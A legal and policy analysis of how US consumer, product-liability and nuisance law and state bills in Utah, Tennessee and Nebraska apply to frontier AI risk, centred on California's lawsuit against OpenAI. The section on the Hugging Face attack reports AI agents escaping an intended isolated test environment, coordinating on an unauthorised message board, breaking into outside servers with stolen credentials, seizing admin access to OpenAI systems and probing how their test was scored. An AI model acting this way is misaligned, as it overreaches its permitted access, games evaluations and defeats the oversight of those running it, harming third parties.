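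On 22 December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It found that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency as writing that it would be wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

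The Rytr case is a bad precedent for anyone who hopes that the FTC will act on a capability test, because a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is also a tool that somebody could misuse. The case is less of a problem for complaints about weight security or loss of control, which would concern the company's own conduct. A developer whose own agents break into another company's servers can't argue, as Rytr's managers could, that a dishonest customer had to act before any harm occurred.

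The FTC seems to accept the difference. In October 2026, after a series of such break-ins, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi reported. These investigative steps may not lead to a lawsuit. But an agency that had just renounced speculation about AI was asking how developers run their experiments, though only after incidents had occurred.

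### Product liability and the Garcia ruling

Product liability law also covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In most American states, a product has a defective design if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. The plaintiff need not show that the same defect hurt someone before, so the first person to fall from a ladder with a weak rung can win a lawsuit against the company that sold it.

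People normally have to be injured before they can sue. One exception is *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court let people who had drunk water contaminated with toxic waste recover the cost of medical checks before they became ill. But those people had already been exposed to the waste, and it is hard to see who could bring a similar claim over a model that sits on its developer's servers.

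Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI shows what the law can do after a death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Character.AI had argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. She declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

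Conway also let Garcia continue suing Google for allegedly supplying part of the technology. If other courts agree, the developer of a frontier model could be liable when another firm's chatbot built on it hurts a child. This child-safety ruling would then give frontier developers a reason to care about design flaws before release. But it was an early ruling by a single trial judge, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested it.

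Product liability also would not help much with an unreleased model, because it applies to products that companies sell or distribute, and a software agent in an internal test is neither sold nor distributed. Someone harmed by such an agent would more likely sue for ordinary negligence, which also requires harm to have occurred.

### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general can investigate and threaten companies without waiting for an injured plaintiff. In December 2025, about forty of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They cited deaths and other injuries, and warned that the companies might already be breaking state law.

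Besides warnings and crisis lines, the attorneys general asked companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, to let independent auditors examine the models and publish the results without the company's approval, and to have procedures for recalling a model that turned out to be dangerous. These requests look much like the frontier duties in SB 53 and Illinois's audit law, though they were meant to address a different danger.

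Ignoring the attorneys general's letter was not itself illegal, and the letter did not ask for tests of weapons capabilities or of what AI agents might do inside the company. It may still have had some legal effect. A company that ignored it would find it harder to argue later that it didn't know about the danger, and a company that publicly agreed to test its models could face a deception claim if it didn't test them.

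### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT‑5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). The models ran as agents in an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated. They ran without the full safeguards of its public products, as is common in tests for dangerous capabilities.

The agents escaped onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. California's lawyers say that OpenAI learned of the break-in only days later,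 when Hugging Face told it.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. The company thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored.

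The attack killed nobody, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so it would fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI may not have had to report it as a critical safety incident either. Consumer law has no such threshold and can apply to a fairly small harm, as long as someone has broken the law.

Fifteen states demanded explanations from OpenAI in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September.

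### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* plays down the idea of "rogue" AI. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A judge can accept that argument without deciding what, if anything, AI systems want.

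The attack on Hugging Face is only part of the case. Bonta's lawyers say that OpenAI's agents also got into a foreign government's health database and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. They also say OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

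One of Bonta's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost either. The statute also lets a judge issue an order against someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so it can apply before harm occurs.

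The other claim is public nuisance, which usually covers things like a polluted river or a blocked road. Bonta argues that unsafe experiments on internet-connected machines similarly interfere with rights the whole public shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants civil penalties, the return of money people lost, and any profits OpenAI made from breaking the law.

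OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

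That reply is partly fair. The FTC is investigating Anthropic too, and if every laboratory has this problem, an order against one of them will leave most of it in place. But a failing can be unlawful even if it is common, and OpenAI made all the repairs it lists after the attack. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations, which remain unproven, in his newsletter on 22 November, saying that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

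### How large the penalty could be

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and Bonta wants it from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation and both defendants are responsible, the most they would pay is

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

For a company of OpenAI's size, that is trivial. But the law doesn't define a violation, and California judges have counted violations differently from case to case. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the agents took about 17,600 separate actions against Hugging Face. The table gives the maximum for several ways of counting, all with two defendants. The last row uses an invented number of customers.

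| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole testing programme | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each incident OpenAI disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
| Each incident it allegedly admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading safety promise | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

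The last way of counting has some precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications, such as brochures, and fined the company $1,250 for each, which implies roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta would have to show which of OpenAI's statements were misleading and how many people in California they reached.

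Counting agents or their actions seems harder to defend. The law prohibits the company's business practice, and OpenAI's managers chose to run the tests once, or perhaps 80 times, but did not choose 17,600 steps in a hack. Even the incidents may be better treated as evidence of a violation than as violations themselves. The judge must also consider how serious and wilful the misconduct was, how long it lasted and what the defendants can afford, so the actual penalty could be well below any of these maximums.

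The large penalties in consumer law depend much more on how many people heard a false promise than on how dangerous the experiment was. A company that ran a far more dangerous test but said nothing about safety could therefore owe less than one that made a false promise, which is an odd result for anyone who wants consumer law to prevent loss of control.

### What a judge could order

The injunction matters more than the penalty because it could change how OpenAI tests its models. A judge might require the company to run hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet, keep monitoring software where the agents can't reach it, and tell the state within a day when an agent escapes. By Shavell's reasoning, a $400,000 fine would do almost nothing to change what a company spends on care. But OpenAI would have to obey the order or risk being held in contempt, however little the precautions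 saved it.

These would in effect be frontier precautions, and they would apply during testing, before any customer used the model. They also would not restrict speech, so OpenAI could not easily use the free-speech arguments that have blocked parts of California's Design Code.

An order to test "safely" would be too vague, as in LabMD, and a precise order may go out of date when the next model escapes its test environment in a new way. The judge could amend the order, but would need technical help to know when. OpenAI says it has already tightened its test environments, and will presumably argue that an order is unnecessary.

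Nuisance law gives Bonta some support for acting against future harm. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical-waste landfill at Wilsonville and remove the waste. The site had not yet injured anyone, but the court thought a serious injury was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe, which is almost exactly the FTC's position in LabMD. The other judges did not adopt his rule.

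California's courts have been fairly generous with nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that made former lead paint manufacturers pay to deal with the paint in older homes, including homes where no child had yet been poisoned. By then doctors had decades of evidence that lead harms children. Judges elsewhere have worried that nuisance law could displace the rest of the law. The Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment over opioid marketing in 2021, partly because it thought the legislature should set policy on dangerous products. OpenAI can make the same objection, though Bonta is complaining about an activity and its effects on other people's computers, which is closer to a traditional nuisance than selling opioids is.

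### The company's own promises

A good part of Bonta's case depends on OpenAI's public statements. His lawyers write that the company made misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to Headwaters Wire, they also accuse OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

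Deception is a useful claim for a prosecutor because it doesn't require proof that harm was likely. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI described its safeguards falsely, he doesn't have to prove that an escaped agent would probably have caused a disaster. But a careful company could avoid such a claim by publishing no safety policy, or one so vague that nobody could show the company had broken it.

SB 53 takes away much of that choice by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A frontier law like this strengthens consumer law by ensuring there is a promise to enforce.

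Consumer law also gives prosecutors little advance warning of danger. If Bonta had known about the weakness in OpenAI's test environment in June 2026, the Unfair Competition Law might have let him ask for an order a month before the attack. But the law did not require OpenAI to tell him about it, and he says that even after the attack the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications. SB 53's regular summaries of internal-use risk go to the state whether or not anybody has complained, so they would have been a better source of warning if OpenAI had recognised the problem and written it down.

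So the case is evidence that consumer law can apply to what a developer does before it releases a model, but weaker evidence that the law can act before harm. Bonta sued four months after the attack, when he had a named victim, a detailed public account of the break-in and dozens of further incidents to cite. If he wins, the injunction will protect people from the next escape, but only after the first one harmed Hugging Face.

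### Attempts to go further

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sought a restriction on frontier AI through a case that began with consumer protection and child safety. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing its dangers, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In September he asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*.

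Judges usually expect a temporary order to prevent the kind of harm that the lawsuit is about. If Uthmeier shows that ChatGPT has been hurting teenagers, that is a good reason to restrict their access while the case continues, but a much weaker reason to stop OpenAI from training a model that no teenager can use. The July attack would be a better reason to stop the training, but it happened after he sued and had nothing to do with children.

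The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It may have had some effect anyway. Bot Mutiny quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. But according to Headwaters Wire's summary of California's complaint, the state's lawyers say OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

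Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, but only over harms to users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media.

The broadest case came from four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used four days later. They want a judge to halt the development of the most advanced models. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), mentions the Hugging Face attack and several smaller incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, but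 it relies heavily on the companies' own predictions. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

If a judge believes Amodei, the harm is likely enough to worry about, even if it isn't "likely" in the Eleventh Circuit's sense. But an executive's guess is weak evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say he has no better basis for estimating the probability than anyone else.

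As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, which Bonta doesn't have to do. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that a medical association could sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to show a similar loss. Even then, California judges can decline an unfair-competition case that would make them settle complex economic policy, as deciding whether five companies may go on developing frontier AI would.

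## What happened to bills that combined child safety and frontier risk

In early 2026, legislators in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska wrote bills that covered both child safety and catastrophic risk, but none became law. All three had Republican sponsors and drew heavily on stories of teenagers who had died after talking to chatbots.

### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia presented HB 286 to a Utah House committee on 27 January by telling Adam Raine's story, according to Cabrera's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (2026). He presented as fact the allegations that OpenAI, trying to keep up with a competitor, had rushed out the version of ChatGPT that Raine used, and that "a teenager paid the price".

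The rushed release was the part of Fiefia's story most relevant to frontier risk, because a company that cuts short its testing for suicide risks to beat a rival might also cut short its testing for weapons risks. The story best supported requiring developers to explain how their risk assessments affect release decisions, but HB 286 required this only for catastrophic risks, not for risks to children.

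Fiefia had already removed a mandatory outside audit from the bill to answer critics who thought it went too far. He promised "no government pre-approval" and said the bill "doesn't touch development". That was an exaggeration, because the public safety plan covered unreleased model weights and models used only inside the company. TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. The committee approved it unanimously. Its backers claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

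On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal argument. Axios reports that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and that they never suggested a change that would satisfy them.

Days later, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside. The bill never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

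The House speaker, Mike Schultz, came closest to giving a reason. He said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state law that told the federal government what to do on national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026). He also said the House would "for sure" go ahead with a separate bill on companion chatbots. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, asked state leaders to revive HB 286 and wrote that AI's risks "are not hypothetical". The group was defending the whole bill, including the parts about weapons and stolen weights. Schultz could offer them the chatbot bill, which dealt with children but left those parts out.

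Fiefia sponsored that chatbot bill too. HB 438 would have required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they weren't talking to a human and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. It would also have banned content promoting suicide to minors. The House passed it 68 to 1 on 20 February. It failed in the Senate on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute, a day before the session ended. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that it fell three votes short.

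Governor Spencer Cox called the loss of HB 438 one of his frustrations with the session. In PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026), he said the White House wanted states to do everything they could to protect children. The bill had no frontier provisions, yet it failed despite the encouragement Cox described.

### Tennessee's SB 2171

The frontier provisions lasted longer in Tennessee. Three House panels approved the bill in March by votes of 7 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), which tracks the House version. At that stage the bill still required developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk.

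Senator Ken Yager, the Senate sponsor, emphasised child safety rather than the frontier provisions. On 24 March he told the Senate Judiciary Committee about families harmed by companion chatbots and said of the bill, "Dear to my heart, it protects children." MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* contrasts this with his remarks to another committee two weeks later, when he supported an amendment removing the frontier provisions.

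At that second hearing, on 7 April, Yager said, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House." He explained that a phone call that morning had led to the change, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the two later states. He also reassured his colleagues that the bill regulated "only chatbots" and didn't regulate companies simply for being frontier developers.

The bill's remaining provisions would still have made a fairly substantial child-safety law. The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) describes a rewritten bill for chatbot companies with at least $25 million in yearly revenue and a million monthly users. They would have had to publish a child safety plan, summarise their risk assessments before adding a new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Unlike Utah's child protection plan, the rewritten bill would have covered companies that rent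 someone else's model.

The Senate sent its own version back to committee on 15 April. The next day, the House adopted the rewrite by 92 votes to 1 and passed the bill 94 to 0. The bill failed even though cutting its frontier provisions had satisfied the White House. The legislature adjourned on 23 April, according to Baker Donelson's *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the bill as dead.

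Tennessee's legislators also weakened a bill that covered only chatbots. As introduced, the CHAT Act would have kept minors away from companion chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. In the version they passed, the legislators ask a state commission to study AI regulation.

### Nebraska's LB 1083

Senator Tanya Storer opened the hearing on Nebraska's bill, LB 1083, on 9 February. She mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves with encouragement from chatbots, and said the bill complied with a recent order from President Trump because the order let states regulate AI as it relates to minors. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* reports that nobody testified against it. Its supporters included the state attorney general's office and the nonprofit Secure AI Project, whose analyst Andrew Doris also spoke for the Tennessee bill. Doris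 argued that developers should write and publish their own safety standards so that the state could hold them to their promises.

White House officials also spoke to lawmakers in Nebraska, according to Axios, though Storer did not comment and there is no public account of a call like Yager's. The committee then made a more drastic change than Tennessee's. Its amendment replaced the entire text of LB 1083 with another senator's chatbot bill, as the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) explains. This removed Storer's child-safety provisions along with the frontier ones. The committee approved the new version 7 to 0.

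The new bill covered fewer subjects but was much stricter about them. Storer had wanted companies to publish plans. The replacement would have required age verification and barred minors from chatbots that claimed to have feelings or tried to build an emotional relationship, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* (2026). Parents could have sued for between $100 and $10,000 per incident. The legislature didn't pass this version either, and postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

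A milder chatbot bill, LB 1185, did better. It would have required disclosures, crisis referrals and safeguards against sexual content for minors. A state technology association supported it, partly because it didn't let individuals sue. Legislators added parts of it to another bill, LB 525, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026).

### What the White House exempted

The order Storer mentioned is Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Its exemption for child safety is narrower than she suggested.

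The order directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, but it does not itself cancel any state law. It directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directs two presidential advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt, or override, conflicting state AI laws.

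The exemption for child-safety laws applies only to the draft law that the advisers recommend. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, says their recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, among other subjects. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

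Doris also read the exemption broadly. He told a Tennessee advisory council in April that SB 2171 qualified because it dealt with child safety and transparency and didn't set rules for building models, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). NetChoice replied to this kind of argument in its case against the original bill, saying that duties on catastrophic risk fell well outside any exemption for children. NetChoice has the better reading, since a plan to prevent the theft of model weights doesn't become a child safety protection by being in the same bill as one.

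In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The most important recommendation for frontier rules is that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The framework's stated reason is that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

The March framework's exception for state child-safety laws is also narrower than the December order's. It recommends that Congress let states enforce their "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including material made with AI. Because California's SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots, Congress could arguably override it and still follow the recommendation. Another passage would preserve "particular laws to protect children", but again as an example of generally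 applicable law.

In practice, the administration has been more lenient toward chatbot rules than a strict reading would require. MultiState describes the administration as blocking frontier rules like California's while letting companion-chatbot rules proceed. Pressure could also be financial. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in federal broadband funding.

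This gives a state legislator an incentive to keep the chatbot provisions and drop the frontier-model provisions. It also encourages sponsors to present a frontier bill as a child-safety bill, hoping that the exemption will protect all of it. But that makes the frontier provisions easier to remove, because the White House can ask for their removal without opposing child safety, and the sponsor can agree while still protecting the children whose stories he told.

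### The bargaining in Congress

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators to trade child-safety laws for a three-year block on state AI regulation, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or appearance. Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text, and free-speech groups objected.

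Tegmark hoped that a child-safety law would be a first step toward frontier rules. But the proposed deal would have suspended states' existing frontier rules in exchange for a child-safety law. Arguments based on harm can win support for a law, but the people who make them don't control what else goes into it.

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different exchange in a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created federal duties much like SB 53's, along with independent audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California,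 New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called this the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written, because a court might read the preemption clause to cover much more than those three laws. Child-safety advocates were among its other opponents. Bullock expected many critics to support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state frontier laws. The alliance between child-safety and frontier campaigners made this frontier bill harder to pass, since each group had state laws it wanted to keep.

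Child safety also competed with frontier risk for attention in the Senate. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup (a session where members amend and vote on bills) before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. He may have had other reasons. By September he was working on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

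Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, so the preemption question was still open three months after the June offer.

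The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act also relies on a duty of care, so this part of child-safety law seems to transfer to frontier AI rules. But the argument for it changed. Cruz wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats, and Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. A legislator who already accepts a duty of care toward children may find a similar duty covering weapons risks less strange, but still needs a reason to think those risks are real.

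In the House, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the version introduced on 23 July would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

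Three serious frontier bills were in Congress by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Its only Republican backer is Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

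None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the decision to leave those laws in place "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In June, even the best-regarded frontier bill included broad preemption of state laws.

### What the security argument achieved

The Trump administration opposed HB 286 in February, but by June it had begun testing and restricting frontier models itself. Bullock attributes the change to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. At the start of June, Trump signed an order for voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The National Security Agency was to lead the testing and look for offensive cyber capabilities.

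On 12 June, four months after the Utah letter, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. Lawfare reported that the government let Anthropic restore access on 1 July.

Officials acted on evidence of what the model could do, the kind that capability testing produces, without requiring that anyone be hurt first. They also went further than Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have allowed, since it gave Utah no power to withdraw a model.

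The security argument had advantages over Fiefia's because the federal officials who heard it already had legal powers they could use, while he needed a majority in two chambers. But Bullock criticises the June decision as an improvised use of powers that weren't designed for AI, with no due process for the company. So a security argument can produce fast action without producing good rules, and the testing programme remained voluntary.

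The administration has since moved closer to the state frontier laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Fiefia had removed an outside audit requirement from HB 286 before the White House called his bill unfixable.

California, New York and Illinois had also passed frontier laws without attaching a child protection plan. Their legislators argued for rules on catastrophic risk directly, and California's did so months before Mythos. But Democrats control all three legislatures and had little reason to heed a phone call from a Republican White House. These laws show that a frontier bill can pass without a child-safety argument, but they don't show that including the argument would have made a bill less likely to pass.

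### Two explanations for the splits

One explanation for what happened in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska is that child-safety arguments aren't enough to get frontier rules passed. Legislators may vote for a bill because of Adam Raine's story without caring about its provisions on model weights, and then drop them at the first objection. The other is that this White House opposed state frontier rules and would have done so whatever arguments their sponsors used.

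The timing favours the second explanation. Legislators in Utah and Tennessee approved the combined bills unanimously in committee, and nobody spoke against Nebraska's at its hearing. Utah's committee ignored TechNet's objection that the two subjects don't belong together. The Utah and Tennessee bills ran into trouble only when the White House intervened. The White House's March framework also supports this explanation, because it opposes *states* regulating AI development and doesn't mention how they justify it. Missouri's liability bill met federal pressure too, although it didn't combine the two subjects.

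The child-safety argument helped the combined bills through their early votes but gave legislators no reason to defend the frontier provisions later. That, rather than White House opposition, explains why the provisions were so easy to remove. Yager's bill lost them on the day of a phone call, and only one member of the Tennessee House voted against the rewrite. Yager had talked mainly about children, so he could accept the cut without changing his argument. If he had spent March warning his colleagues about pathogens, he would have had to explain in April why he was no longer worried about them.

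My reading of how much each of the two explanations contributed applies only to the splits, because neither explains why the bills died. Utah's chatbot bill had no frontier provisions and still failed. Tennessee's rewritten bill died in the Senate after the White House had got what it wanted. Legislatures with short sessions let many popular bills die, and that may be the whole explanation.

The three cases are also weaker evidence than they look because they were not very independent of one another. The bills were similar, the same nonprofit supported at least two of them, and staff from the same White House office or their colleagues intervened in all three states within about two months.

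Better evidence would come from a Republican-led state whose legislators argued for a frontier bill purely on security grounds. If the White House opposed that bill just as firmly, the child-safety argument was probably not the problem in 2026. A combined bill in a Democratic-led state would test the other explanation, since this White House would have less influence there. If legislators still dropped the frontier provisions when industry objected, the argument would be the problem. Records of what officials told Fiefia and Yager would also help show whether the officials objected to particular duties or to any state frontier law.

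Utah could provide some of this evidence soon. Fiefia has said he will keep working on the approach, and the legislature meets again in January 2027. The White House now wants frontier developers to hire outside auditors, so if Fiefia restores the audit requirement and the White House sends another letter calling his bill unfixable, it will be hard to believe that the administration objects to the duties themselves. If the White House stays out and Utah's legislators still keep only the chatbot provisions, that will show that Adam Raine's story was not enough to persuade them to regulate model weights.
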